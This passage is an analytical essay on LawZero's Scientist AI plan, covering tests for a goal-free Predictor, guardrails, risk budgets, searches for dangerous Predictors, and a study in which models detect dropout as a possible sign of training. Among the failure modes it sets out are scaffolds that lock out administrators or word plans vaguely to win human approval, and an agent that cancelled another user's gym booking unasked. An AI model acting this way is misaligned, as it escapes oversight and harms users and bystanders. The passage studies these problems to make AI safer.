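To pass, a contextualiser would have to misfile very few claims in a large, hand-checked sample drawn from many subjects and languages, and no one type of source could cause most of the errors. It would fail if a company could get its claims filed as facts by formatting a press release like instrument output, even if the average error rate were low. Bengio and colleagues concede that contextualisation doesn't rule out attacks on the contextualiser. They specify only what it must do and leave validating its performance to future work.

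### Whether "true" means true

The next milestone is a Predictor that distinguishes "X is true" from "people say X". Bengio and colleagues suggest several kinds of test, which the example of Norvale's heater can illustrate. Given the evidence, the probability that the heater is safe was 24%, despite the brochure's claim that it was safe.

| Test | Statement | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal pair | "The heater is safe" | 24% |
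| Minimal pair | "Norvale stated that the heater is safe" | almost 100% |
| Paraphrase | "The heater does not endanger its users" | 24% |
| Translation | "Le radiateur est sans danger" | 24% |
| Contradiction | "The heater is unsafe" | 76% |
| Entailment | "The heater is safe and costs under $100" | at most 24% |

A minimal pair is two statements that differ only in the feature under test. Bengio and colleagues would also test subjects where the training data are almost entirely claims, because the Predictor has had little direct training on facts in those subjects.

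A Predictor could pass all of these tests and still take "the heater is safe" to mean "well-informed people would call the heater safe". To catch this, testers need cases where the evidence contradicts the experts. They could invent a heater and give the Predictor fifty expert reviews calling it safe, temperature logs showing it overheating, and a record that the reviewers never saw the logs. The Predictor should assign a low probability to "the heater is safe" and a high one to "experts call the heater safe". If it assigns a high probability to both, it has failed, even if it did well on the table.

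Bengio and colleagues also suggest reading samples of the Explainer's proposals. For the invented heater, good proposals would mention a faulty thermostat or reviewers who lacked the logs. If the proposals mostly concerned what reviewers tend to write, that would be evidence against the assumption that facts explain text better than habits do.

### Fine-tuning an existing model first

Nobody can run these tests on a Predictor yet, but researchers could run them on an existing language model fine-tuned with the Scientist AI objective on contextualised data, as Bengio and colleagues suggest.

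A fair version of this experiment would need at least three copies of the same model, trained with equal amounts of computing power. One would get the contextualised records and the new objective, another the same records with ordinary next-word training, and the last the original documents with ordinary training. If both copies trained on the records improved by the same amount, the improvement would be due to the records and not the objective. Researchers could then give all three the tests above. They could also reuse the setup in which critic models inflated the grades of their peers, and ask each copy for the probability that the firm's guidelines require a C. An honest answer should stay the same when a file describes a long friendship with the model under review.

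This experiment seems well worth doing, because it could show fairly quickly whether contextualisation helps at all. But it could not show that the resulting model has no goals, because fine-tuning might only hide the model's habit of imitating people, and only in the situations testers thought of. A bad result would be ambiguous too, since the old habit, not the new method, might have caused it.

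It couldn't test the argument that dangerous Predictors are rare either, because that argument is about networks that start from random weights. It also couldn't show that a new network can learn language, facts and reasoning from contextualised records alone, which is perhaps the largest engineering question in the plan.

### Measuring forecasts of rare harms

A guardrail must estimate how much a command changes the chance of harm. Researchers can test this in simulations by replaying them with and without the command, but rare disasters take many replays to measure. Suppose a command raises the chance of a disaster from 0.1% to 1%, a rise of 2.31 in log-odds. With 1,000 replays of each version, researchers would expect ten disasters with the command and one without it, and more than a third of the time they would see none without it. With 100,000 replays of each, they would expect about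 1,000 disasters with the command and 100 without it, which is enough to measure the rise to within about 0.2 in log-odds.

A Predictor would do well on this test if its estimated rises were usually within a few tenths of the measured ones, across many kinds of harm. It would fail if it answered 5% both times. Current language models are far from passing, judging by their forecasts of rare events in the simulated city. Even a Predictor that succeeded in simulations might forecast harms poorly in a real hospital or bank, where nobody can replay events.

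Forecasts that affect their own outcomes need a separate test. Bengio and colleagues require the Predictor to treat a published forecast as an outside intervention, which can change the future but carries no information about the past. If a tester tells the Predictor that the system will publish a 90% chance that a bank fails, the Predictor may raise its estimate of the chance of failure next month, because depositors might panic. Its estimate of the bank's losses last year should not change. Bengio and colleagues suggest building such toy situations and adding the results to the training data.

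They also propose an estimator of how wrong the Predictor's risk estimates are likely to be, so that the guardrail can be stricter when the likely error is large. If the estimated rise were 0.7 and the likely error 0.4, a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would block the command, because the two add up to 1.1. The estimator would also need testing on rare harms, for which examples are just as scarce.

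### Searching for dangerous Predictors

A Predictor that forecasts well on average might still understate harm in the few cases that matter. LawZero's safety theorem addresses this with R_shell, the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any loss band. Bengio and colleagues suggest a way to try to disprove their claim about R_shell.

Researchers would record the errors of many randomly initialized networks and many independently trained ones to see which loss bands training passes through. Red teams, who try to make a system fail, or automated searches would then look within narrow bands for Predictors that could cause a given harm, especially in bands where training concentrates. Finding many in one band would refute the claim that R_shell is small for that harm.

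A search that rewards danger, much as Tom Goldstein's team rewarded failure in order to find bad classifiers, can show that dangerous Predictors exist, but it gives little evidence of how common they are. To estimate what share of the Predictors in a band are dangerous, researchers need to sample the band without favouring dangerous ones. Bengio and colleagues mention methods from statistical physics and stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to each training step so that the network keeps moving among settings. The proportion of time it spends in dangerous settings gives an estimate of their share, provided that it doesn't get stuck in one region.

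Finding no dangerous Predictors would prove much less. If researchers drew 3,000 Predictors at random from a band and none was dangerous, they could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 Predictors in that band were dangerous. But training might still multiply that share by 100, and the theorem would then allow a 10% chance of a dangerous Predictor. Bengio and colleagues accept that such tests can refute their claim but can't prove it on their own.

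Deciding whether a Predictor is dangerous also requires the posterior, so it is practical to start with a small artificial world where a computer can calculate the posterior exactly. Researchers could train thousands of small Predictors there and count the dangerous ones without relying on the theorem. They should also plant a few dangerous Predictors to check that their search can find them. Finding the planted ones and no others would be the best available result, although larger networks might share errors in ways that small ones don't.

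In a related test, researchers would check whether training could accidentally favour dangerous Predictors. They would compare Predictors with similar training error to see whether features such as the slope or curvature of the error predict which ones are dangerous. Suppose one in 1,000 Predictors is dangerous overall, but one in five is dangerous among those with an unusually flat slope. Training that happened to favour flat slopes could make dangerous Predictors up to 200 times as common. In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed no results from any of these searches.

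### A possible sign of being in training

All these tests assume that a Predictor behaves the same way under test as in use. LawZero's one published experiment suggests that a network might be able to tell the two apart by something other than a question's wording, which would seem to be the only clue available to a Predictor without memory.

Some developers train networks with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network's internal activity so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any one part. They normally turn it off when people start using the model. A network that could notice dropout would therefore have evidence that it was in training, whatever question it was given. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, tested whether language models notice such disturbances. They compared dropout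 with Gaussian noise, which adds small random amounts to the activity. Developers sometimes use Gaussian noise when a model is answering questions.

The researchers gave two sentences to each of eight open models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. They disturbed the model's activity while it processed one of the sentences, then asked it which sentence had been affected. Once the disturbance was strong enough, every model was right about 80% of the time or more, and most were always right. The disturbance might have just made the models more likely to pick the affected sentence, so the researchers also asked easy questions, such as which sentence was about animals. Over a range of strengths, the models still answered these questions correctly at least 95% of the time.

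In the test with only one sentence, the models had to answer whether there had been any disturbance. When there was none, no model answered yes more than 12.6% of the time. At the strongest settings, most models answered yes at least 66% of the time for dropout and at least 95.9% of the time for noise.

Naming the kind of disturbance, dropout or noise, was much harder. Only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B improved steadily as both kinds got stronger. Qwen3-32B was strongly biased towards answering "dropout", so it identified dropout correctly 95.8% of the time at the weakest setting and 99.0% at the strongest, while its accuracy on noise rose from 4.4% to only 14.5%. These gains are small, but none of fifty control pairs of unrelated labels, such as "X" and "Y", produced the same pattern. Most of the other models could learn the difference from a few labelled examples.

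This matters for LawZero because it could not rely much on an honest test result if the checker can tell when a wrong answer will lead to correction. The researchers point out that a model trained with dropout has an incentive to behave differently when it notices the dropout. If the answer it would otherwise give would lead to a correction to its weights, it can give the expected answer during training and the other one later. In Olmo 3.1, the only model whose training stages the researchers could compare, the ability to locate a disturbance was already above chance after pretraining, before any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Leaving those later stages out of the Predictor's training would therefore not necessarily prevent it from developing this ability.

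The study does not show that any model used the clue to change its behaviour. The models discussed disturbances because someone asked about them, and according to their technical documents, developers had not trained them with either kind of disturbance. But noise is only one possible clue. Fornasiere and colleagues cite a 2026 report from Anthropic that its recent models can distinguish training data from data they encounter in use.

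LawZero could train the Predictor without dropout, as many developers now do, or keep dropout on during use and accept some loss of accuracy. The choice also affects the proposal by Bengio and colleagues to add controlled noise to training. If engineers added that noise to the network's activity and removed it before deployment, they might give the network the clue they want to avoid. Noise in the weight updates seems safer in this respect because it does not disturb the network's activity while it processes a question.

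### Guarding other developers' agents

LawZero's guardrail would have to work on agents that LawZero didn't train. According to Be Giant, it will first evaluate the actions of systems such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A convincing trial would use agents from several developers, on tasks that the guardrail's designers had not seen. It would compare the Predictor with an ordinary language model doing the same job at a similar cost. The Predictor would succeed if the agents caused less harm and completed about as many tasks.

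The checker would fail the trial if the improvement came from stopping work, as in the experiment with reversed verdicts. It would also fail if it only matched the ordinary model, because LawZero would then have spent a lot on a checker with no visible advantage. Any advantage should be clearest where ordinary checkers are biased, so the trial should include cases in which an honest verdict would get another AI shut down.

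Guardrails that use ordinary language models have partly reached this milestone. Zhao and colleagues' gate made agents safer in office work, but not reliably in household tasks. The Predictor has no comparable results.

### A safety case for a complete agent

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Bengio and colleagues list safety cases for agents built on a trusted Predictor as future work. Their existing argument covers the Predictor alone and excludes deliberate misuse. They also note that a scaffold that calls both an untrusted agent and the Predictor may be agentic as a whole, even if the Predictor is not.

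A safety case would have to show that the whole deployment stays within its risk limit, and a rule about single actions doesn't by itself guarantee this. Bengio and colleagues mention several ways to connect such a rule to the overall limit, including a fixed limit for every action and a running risk budget. With a budget of 1 in log-odds, the scaffold would subtract the estimated rise in risk from the budget each time it approved an action. After three actions that each added 0.3, 0.1 would be left, so the scaffold would refuse an action that added 0.2, though it would have approved the same action at the start.

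A budget is more flexible than a fixed limit, but someone has to show that the increases in risk from each action sum to the total risk. A checker that judged actions separately might see no harm in copying a password file or in opening a network connection, even if together they complete a theft. A checker that saw the full history could catch the second step. Starting a new budget for every task, which Bengio and colleagues also mention, would weaken this protection because an agent could spread a plan over several tasks.

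An outside reviewer should be able to follow the safety case from the identified harm to the evidence for each step. If an essential step rests only on an untested assumption, such as that the ideal guardrail would be safe over a whole deployment, the case has failed, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. To take over an agent's work, the system would also have to finish a similar share of the tasks at a cost users would accept.

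### LawZero's plans and resources

LawZero's plans have changed little since the February 2025 paper. LawZero now describes a "multi-step pathway" and expects its system to oversee agents, contribute to scientific discoveries and improve understanding of AI's risks.

A complete replacement for today's models is the least certain part of LawZero's plans. Patriquin (2026) reported in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that LawZero's immediate goal was a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models. Catherine Saine, a LawZero vice-president, hoped to work with companies such as the Canadian developer Cohere. "Maybe at the end we'll have a totally new model," she said, one that could be an alternative to ChatGPT or Claude. She also said LawZero saw several ways people might eventually use its work.

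LawZero's resources grew quickly in 2026. It had started with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components of Scientist AI, but did not state the amount. On 16 September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million. Fortin (2026), in *ALL IN 2026*, reported that the money would pay for more researchers and for computing infrastructure, some of it in Canada with Hypertec and 5C, and that LawZero planned an office in Berlin. LawZero had about 40 employees in July, and its executive director, Sam Ramadori, told Patriquin that it could reach 100 within a year.

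The C$300 million is a maximum. Even if LawZero receives all of it, money and computing power will help more with training a large network from scratch than with the parts of the design that nobody has specified yet, such as the complete training objective. LawZero's published results so far consist of theory and the study of disturbances in other developers' models.

LawZero could have a useful guardrail ready for the product demonstrations it plans for 2027 by fine-tuning an existing model, much as Chen and colleagues did for SafePred. This would not require a contextualiser or a Predictor trained from scratch. Such a product might well make agents safer, but the theorem about dangerous Predictors would not apply to it. Buyers who care about that theorem should ask which weights the network started from and whether outsiders can run the heater tests on it.

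## Building an agent from a predictor without goals

With a guardrail, somebody else's agent still does the work. The last milestone is an agent that does the work itself, with the Predictor at its centre. Building one requires adding a goal, plans and a way of choosing between them, all of which LawZero keeps out of the Predictor. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) described stronger monitors as the short-term use of a non-agentic system and redesigning the agent itself as the longer-term use, though he added that he didn't have all the answers.

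### Three arrangements

Developers could combine the Predictor with an agent in three ways, which differ in how much of the work they leave to an untrusted model.

| | Outside guardrail | Scored proposals | Full replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the goal is | in the agent's instructions and weights | in the scaffold, and perhaps also in the proposer's weights | in the scaffold |
| What proposes actions | the agent | an untrusted model | a generator built from Scientist AI's own components |
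| What the Predictor forecasts | harm from one action | harm and success for each proposal | harm and success for each proposal |
| What chooses | the agent, subject to a veto | the scaffold | the scaffold |

LawZero's first products would be external guardrails. When proposals are scored, ordinary code chooses among them, but a model that may have goals of its own still writes them. A full replacement removes that model too, and is the only arrangement in which no part has had the training that Bengio blames for hidden goals.

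### Deploying a software patch

Lu and Bengio illustrate this kind of agent with a software patch. In their description, people assign the goal and set the limits, the scaffold holds the goal and proposes actions, and the Predictor forecasts the results. Suppose a hospital must fix a vulnerability in its records server by Friday. An engineer writes the goal into the scaffold as "the vulnerability is closed by Friday" and names one harm, "the records service goes down".

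With scored proposals, the scaffold sends the goal to an ordinary language model, which generates three plans. The scaffold then queries the Predictor for each plan's chance of success and chance of causing an outage. If nobody does anything, the chance of an outage is 1%, because an attacker might use the vulnerability.

| Plan | Chance of success | Chance of an outage | Rise in log-odds of an outage |
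|---|---|---|---|
| Install the patch everywhere tonight | 97% | 8% | 2.15 |
| Try it on one machine, then install it on the rest | 90% | 1.5% | 0.41 |
| Block the affected connection and leave the patch for later | 70% | 0.5% | 0 |

At a threshold of 1, the scaffold discards the first plan and picks the most promising of the others, which is to try the patch on one machine. It runs the first step, records the output and queries the Predictor for proposals again. The Predictor has no memory, so the scaffold has to keep the history and include it in every query.

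The untrusted model can no longer choose the plan, but it can still influence the result through the plans it proposes. If it favored blocking the connection, it could suggest only that plan and two obviously bad ones. It could also add the same unnecessary step to all three plans, such as creating a remote account "for monitoring", and the forecasts of outages would not reveal the account's purpose.

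In a full replacement, Scientist AI's own components have to produce the list. The easiest way would be to ask the Predictor what a skilled engineer would do next and then do it. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues described almost exactly this as a way a user might turn the system into an agent, perhaps unintentionally. This method also brings back imitation, because the plans would be those a person would make, with that person's motives.

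The alternative is to train a generator to propose plans according to the Predictor's estimates of how well they would work. The most detailed design of this type is for scientific experiments. Suppose the hospital's server slows down after the patch, and a memory fault and a failing disk are equally likely causes. Timing the server again wouldn't help distinguish them, because it would be slow in either case. A memory reading would be high 90% of the time with a memory fault and 10% of the time with a failing disk. On average, this reading would reduce uncertainty about the cause from 0.69 to 0.33 (measured using natural logarithms), an information gain of about 0.37.

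Bengio and colleagues would train one network to estimate this gain. For each training example, the system would sample an experiment, then a theory, then a result that the theory predicts. A second network would learn to propose experiments with a high estimated gain, and a guardrail would reject dangerous ones. Bengio said in his talk that each piece is non-agentic but the assembled system is agentic, and that he thinks it has "pretty strong guarantees of safety". He didn't give a proof, and the 2025 paper warns that such a system might tamper with its sources of information to make the measured gain larger. The paper sensibly suggests ruling out such tampering in the definition of an experiment, but the need for this precaution shows that even a goal as harmless as learning needs limits.

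### How a goal can come back through the scaffold

The main objection to such agents does not depend on any fault in the Predictor. It has three premises:

1. Code that picks the action most likely to achieve a goal is an optimiser.
2. For many goals, having more resources or facing less interference makes success more likely.
3. Some of the actions the code can choose from would gain resources or reduce interference.

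The conclusion is that the whole system will sometimes seek power, even though the Predictor has no preference about anything.

The first premise is close to a definition, but optimisers vary in strength. Code that chooses among three plans can't do much better than the best idea somebody suggested, while code that chooses among a million can find plans no person would have thought of, including some that nobody would want.

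The hospital's patch illustrates the second premise. Administrators sometimes interrupt or reverse an installation when something looks wrong, which is partly why the cautious plan has only a 90% chance of success. Suppose a fourth plan is the same as the cautious one except that it suspends the other administrators' access until Friday. Since nobody can disturb the work, its chance of success is 96%, and its chance of an outage is 1.2%. The log-odds of an outage rise by only 0.18, so the scaffold picks this plan, even though nothing in its code tells it to take control of the server.

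Ordinary agents already find such routes. Lu and Bengio describe an Australian user who asked an OpenClaw agent running on Claude whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent discovered that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and tested this by removing the person at the front, which moved its user up to third. He hadn't asked for this and told the agent to undo it, but the agent couldn't restore the booking. Lu and Bengio also report that the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so mainly to learn how an automated grader worked. They wanted their answers to look legitimate, but the grader checked only whether the answers were correct.

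Those agents had been trained with reinforcement learning, which may have made them more inclined to behave this way. But a scaffold that ranked actions by the user's resulting place on the waiting list would also have put the cancellation near the top. An honest Predictor would make this more likely, because it would correctly forecast that the cancellation would work.

The third premise depends on what the proposer comes up with. *Tools want to become agents* adds a reason to expect trouble as systems improve. A good plan makes effective use of all of its owner's resources, and the AI is one of the most useful. A system that people only ask for advice may therefore advise them to give it more to do. For the hospital, it might propose a plan in which the scaffold takes over all future updates.

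Sampling likely plans instead of picking the best one doesn't necessarily help. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that such sampling might mimic the maximisation of a reward. Suppose a scaffold queries the Predictor for the plan people probably followed, given that they reached the goal. Suppose also that one plan in 1,000 is ruthless and that ruthless plans succeed 90% of the time. If ordinary plans succeed half the time, only about 0.2% of successful plans are ruthless. If the goal is so hard that ordinary plans succeed once in 10,000 attempts, about 90% of successful plans are ruthless. A hard goal can therefore have the same effect as a search for the best plan, even though the code never runs that search.

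Bengio and colleagues suggest refusing questions whose premise is very improbable. In the hard case, the overall chance of success is about 0.1%, so a cut-off of 1% would block the question. It would also block honest requests for help with things people rarely manage to do, which include some of the tasks where a very capable AI would be most useful.

### Harm limits, short tasks and human approval

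The obvious fix is to add a harm, such as "people can no longer stop or reverse the update". The Predictor would forecast that suspending everyone's access raises the chance of this from 0.1% to 99%. The log-odds rise by 11.5, so the scaffold rejects the plan. Limits like this work well against methods that somebody has thought of, but the scaffold then picks the best remaining plan. That might be to install the patch at 3 a.m., when no administrator is awake to interrupt. Everyone would still have access, so the Predictor could truthfully report that people were able to stop the update. A wide search will also tend to find plans whose harm the Predictor underestimates, and this problem becomes more serious as agents grow stronger.

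The engineer could also have the scaffold stop searching once it finds an acceptable plan, such as any plan with at least an 85% chance of success. The scaffold would then not favor a plan with a 96% chance over one with a 90% chance. This change takes little effort and is useful for easy goals. But if ordinary plans rarely achieve the goal, requiring an 85% chance of success again selects extreme plans.

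Another reply is that people can read the goal. This is an improvement on an agent whose goals are spread through its weights, and Bengio gives it as the advantage of building agents this way. It deals with goals that nobody specified, but does much less about badly specified goals, even when people can read them, as they could the gym user's request. The subgoal of keeping administrators away from the server isn't written in the scaffold. An auditor could find it only by reading the plans, and with scored proposals the auditor would also have to worry about the goals of the model that wrote them.

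Keeping tasks short addresses the subgoals more directly. Suppose an agent spends ten minutes gaining control of an extra account, which then saves one minute on each later step. The account wastes time in a five-step task but saves more than eight hours in a 500-step task. Bengio and colleagues list short planning horizons among the ways to make an agent safer, along with narrow knowledge and a limited set of actions, though they note that narrow agents could still collude. But people want agents for long tasks. An operator who split a month's work into short tasks and passed the notes from one to the next would bring back much of the incentive to pursue such subgoals, particularly if the scaffold scored each task by how well it prepared for the next.

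Human approval can fail in a less obvious way, when the scaffold picks the description of a plan that is most likely to get it approved. Suppose a person must approve the plan that suspends the other administrators. The Predictor forecasts a 30% chance of approval if the description mentions the suspension, and 85% if it refers to "temporary change controls" instead. Once approved, the plan works 96% of the time, so the overall chances of success are about 29% and 82%, and the scaffold chooses the vague description. Every forecast is honest, but the system misleads the person who is supposed to control it. The engineer can prevent this by keeping the chance of approval out of the score and having fixed code write the description from the Predictor's answers to a standard list of questions.

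The objection shows that an agent can be unsafe even if its Predictor has no goals, but it doesn't show that such an agent would be as dangerous as an ordinary one. The hospital's engineer can ask the Predictor whether a plan would make the agent harder to stop, and the Predictor has no stake in the answer. With an ordinary agent, the model that answers this question may have goals that the plan serves. This advantage seems considerable to me, but it depends on the engineer asking the right questions and on the Predictor being honest.

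LawZero's safety theorem covers only the Predictor, not the agents built from it. A scaffold that locks out administrators could still contain a perfectly honest Predictor. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 argument also excludes systems in which several Predictors interact. They describe their rule about audited criteria for the scaffold as sufficient for their own analysis, but not as a full set of requirements for more capable agents.

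### The dispute over tools and agents

If agents are this hard to make safe, people could use the Predictor only for advice. The argument over whether such a tool could compete with agents is older than language models. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, complained that the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk, had neglected the distinction between tools and agents. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his main example, Google Maps, which is far better than he is at planning routes but has no "utility" to maximise. It displays a route, and the driver decides whether to follow it.

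Karnofsky also sketched how a much more capable tool might work. The program would predict the outcome of every possible action, calculate how well each outcome served the user's wishes, and report the best action. This is the same optimiser as the hospital's scaffold, except that the program's last line displays the action instead of carrying it out, so changing that line would turn the tool into an agent.

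Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, argued in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that the sketch leaves four things unexplained: how the program understands what the user wants, how it predicts outcomes, how it finds good actions without checking all of them, and how it explains the result. No program can check every action, so the plan it reports depends on how it searches as well as on the goal. Explanations are also difficult, because a program that chooses them by how good their results are may tell the user something false because acting on it turns out well.

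LawZero's design now addresses some of this. The Predictor would forecast outcomes, the Explainer would state the facts behind a forecast, and people would write down what they want in ordinary language. The design still mostly lacks a method for finding good actions. Yudkowsky's point about search also weakens the reply that people can inspect the goal, because two scaffolds with the same goal but different search methods could produce very different plans.

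Karnofsky and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what people would build. Karnofsky expected AI to develop as a tool because he thought most software makes suggestions. Yudkowsky replied that most software acts without waiting for approval. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mixture and trading programs place orders within microseconds, because a person's approval isn't worth the delay. Both were partly right. Language models first reached the public mainly as tools that answered questions. Companies then built agents from them, and many users now let these agents work without step-by-step approval.

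In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern made the stronger claim that tools will be less intelligent than agents, as well as less efficient and less valuable, because "all problems are reinforcement-learning problems". Even a system that only answers questions has to decide which calculation to run next and which examples to study, and one that learns from the results of these decisions should get better at them. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven, and that laboratories build agents because their customers want them.

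LawZero can match one of these two advantages more easily than the other. An agent saves time by acting without approval, and a scaffold built around the Predictor could do that too, but it would need extra computing power. To compare the hospital's first three plans and the option of doing nothing on two named harms, the scaffold needs eight forecasts of harm, plus a forecast of success for each of the three plans, before it takes its first step.

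The advantage of learning by doing is harder to match. Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 that a system could partly match it by practising inside a model of the world. Their example is Go, whose rules fit on a page. AlphaGo became better than any human by playing games generated from those rules, while a program that only copied experts would have stayed near their level. Scientist AI would similarly learn from artificial examples that it generates from its theories.

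This is a good reply to the claim that every capable system must learn by acting in the real world. It is less convincing for patching servers than for Go, because nobody has a short set of rules that describes a hospital's computers. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a search can find "false treasures", plans that work only because the model of the world is wrong, and they hope that considering several theories at once will reduce the problem. They say researchers have yet to try these methods at the scale of the leading models. It is unclear whether a system that practises this way could keep up with agents that learn from real results, and most of the commercial evidence so far favours the agents.

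### Using tools without learning to steer

Gathering information often requires action, such as searching a database or running a program. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues have the scaffold take these actions. They allow a tool call only if it reduces the error in the answer to the current question. The Predictor may use the result only as information to condition on, and the call must not train the Predictor to influence the world. New documents must go through contextualisation first.

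For example, before forecasting an outage, the hospital's scaffold could check which software version the server is running or download the manufacturer's notes on the patch.

The system needs a component that decides which tools to use. Bengio and colleagues say that if this component is a trained model, its training should reward it for making answers more accurate, not for having effects in the world. For example, it would be rewarded for looking up a software version number if that improved the forecast, whether or not anyone installed a patch.

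This rule is less clear for tools that change something than for tools that only read information. For example, a network scan might crash an old machine, which would make it very easy to predict whether that machine will be working tomorrow. A model rewarded for accuracy could learn to choose such scans for that reason. Restricting it to tools that can't change anything would avoid this, but would also prevent it from trying the patch on a test machine, which may be its most informative option. The guardrail should probably check tests like that, as it does other actions.

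The rules answer the complaint that a system without goals would have to wait for information, but they only partly answer Gwern's objection. A coding agent can learn which tools to use from a huge number of scored attempts, whereas the Predictor would learn from records of past tool use in its dataset. Those records could include other companies' agents, so the Predictor might benefit from their trial and error. But it could not practise on the specific questions where its own judgement is weak.

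### Why trial and error would forfeit the safety argument

A developer under pressure from competitors might decide to train the Predictor on the results of its own deployments after all. Suppose the patching system runs at thousands of hospitals, and the developer gives the Predictor one point for each completed patch and takes away ten for each outage. For one type of patch the true chance of an outage is 3%, compared with 1% if nobody installs it. An honest forecast raises the log-odds by 1.12, so the guardrail blocks the patch and the Predictor scores nothing. A forecast of 2% raises them by only 0.70 and the patch goes ahead. The average score is then

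0.97 × 1 − 0.03 × 10 = 0.67,

so training will push the forecast down from 3% to 2%. The developer might even be happy with this, because patching may well be worth a 3% risk. But the number no longer describes only the evidence, because it now includes a judgement about which risks are worth taking.

The safety argument then fails, because it rests mainly on there being no training signal that leads towards dangerous Predictors. The developer has now supplied one, since forecasts low enough to get a patch approved tend to earn points. Thousands of underestimates would no longer have to arise by coincidence, because the same reward produces all of them. Training also no longer targets the posterior, so more computing power would bring the Predictor closer to the wrong answer. Bengio and colleagues say that training the Predictor on feedback from its own actions falls outside the setting they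 analysed and brings back the pressure they designed Scientist AI to avoid.

The developer could instead train only the generator of plans by trial and error and leave the Predictor alone, which would keep the argument about the Predictor intact. But the generator would then have learned to get results, along with whatever goals came with that, and the full replacement would again be an untrusted model with a Predictor scoring its proposals. This may be the most realistic version of the design for a developer who needs the performance, but it requires a Predictor good enough to catch a capable planner.

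### How scaffolds change measured safety

Even a good Predictor might behave differently once a scaffold controls what it sees, and there is evidence that ordinary language models do. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models on questions about bias, truthfulness, flattery and unnecessary refusals. The models answered directly or through one of three scaffolds, for a total of 60,112 scored answers.

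One scaffold had the model alternate between reasoning and acting, and another used several agents. Each lowered the share of safe answers by only 0.8 percentage points on average. The third, called map-reduce, split each question into parts, sent the parts to separate copies of the model and combined their answers. It lowered the share by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

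The 7.3-point drop happened because many of the questions were multiple choice, and the scaffold usually dropped the list of options when it split them up. In a sample of 150 questions, 75 started with options, but no more than five still had them when they reached any one copy. So the copies were often answering open questions instead, and Gringras found that the format alone could change a safety score by about 5 to 20 points. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, since a program read the multiple-choice answers and another model judged the open ones. The drop therefore doesn't mean that the models themselves had become less safe.

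The averages also obscure large differences between models. On the questions about flattery, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A developer who had tested the scaffold with only one of these models would have badly misjudged its effect on the other.

These tests covered short answers, not actions with consequences, and none of the models was a Predictor. But an agent built on a Predictor could easily fail the way map-reduce did. If the hospital's scaffold divided an update into forty commands and asked about each one separately, it would remove the information that could reveal a dangerous combination. Even an honest Predictor would then assess each command without considering their combined effect.

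For Lu and Bengio, the assembled system needs its own safety checks, even if every component has passed. For the hospital, this means testing the Predictor together with the code that writes its questions, and repeating the tests when that code changes.

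## Reliability with stronger agents, longer tasks and wider use

A test of an assembled system covers one agent, tasks of a certain length and a certain number of users. Once the system is in service, the agent tends to become more capable, the tasks longer and the users more numerous, and each change can make a guardrail less reliable. Small risks add up over longer tasks. An agent that considers more plans is more likely to find one that the guardrail misses. A more capable agent may also do things that the Predictor can't interpret. Organisations that rely on copies of the same Predictor are all exposed to the same mistakes.

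### Small risks that add up

Suppose a guardrail blocks any action that raises the log-odds of a harm by 0.01 or more (its threshold α). An agent takes 1,000 actions that each raise the log-odds by 0.005, so the guardrail allows them all. If the increases add up, the log-odds rise by 5, and the chance of a harm that started at 0.1% rises to about 13%, even if every forecast was correct.

LawZero's safety argument requires that this doesn't happen, and that a guardrail using the exact posterior would keep the total rise within A_safe over the whole deployment. Bengio and colleagues say that somebody has to check or assume this condition separately for each harm and each way of deploying the system. A system that meets it on 100-step tasks may fail it on 10,000-step tasks, even with the same Predictor and threshold.

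The main theorem, about how rarely training produces a dangerous Predictor, is also useless if the condition fails. If the exact posterior would exceed A_safe behind its guardrail, so would almost any Predictor close to it. Nearly all of the most accurate Predictors would then count as dangerous, so better training would make a dangerous one more likely.

Whether the increases add up to the total depends partly on how the scaffold words its questions. If each forecast takes account of everything released so far and assumes that the system will withhold everything afterwards, each increase starts where the previous one ended. The increases then sum to exactly the total, apart from the effect of news that arrives in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues instead use a definition that leaves the rule for all other answers unchanged. Under that definition, the sum can be larger or smaller than the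 total.

The suggested running risk budget, set at 1, would let the agent take only 200 of its 1,000 actions. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) describes a similar budget for agents built on language models. If a step would exceed the remaining budget, the system tries a different action, and after several failures (three, for example) it gives a fixed safe response and ends the task. Ending the task is a good fallback for a chatbot, but a poor one for an agent that has moved half of a hospital's records to a new server. Before the agent takes its first step, the scaffold should therefore set aside enough of the budget to finish or undo the job.

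A budget also makes small forecasting errors matter. The first of the 1,000 actions raises the chance of harm from 0.1% to 0.1005%, and a Predictor that rounded this rise to zero would never use up any of the budget. Random errors would use up the budget too quickly, because the rule counts an estimated fall in the chance of harm as zero. If an action has no effect on the harm but estimates of its effect vary with a standard deviation of 0.01, the average recorded rise is 0.004, so about 250 harmless actions would exhaust a budget of 1.

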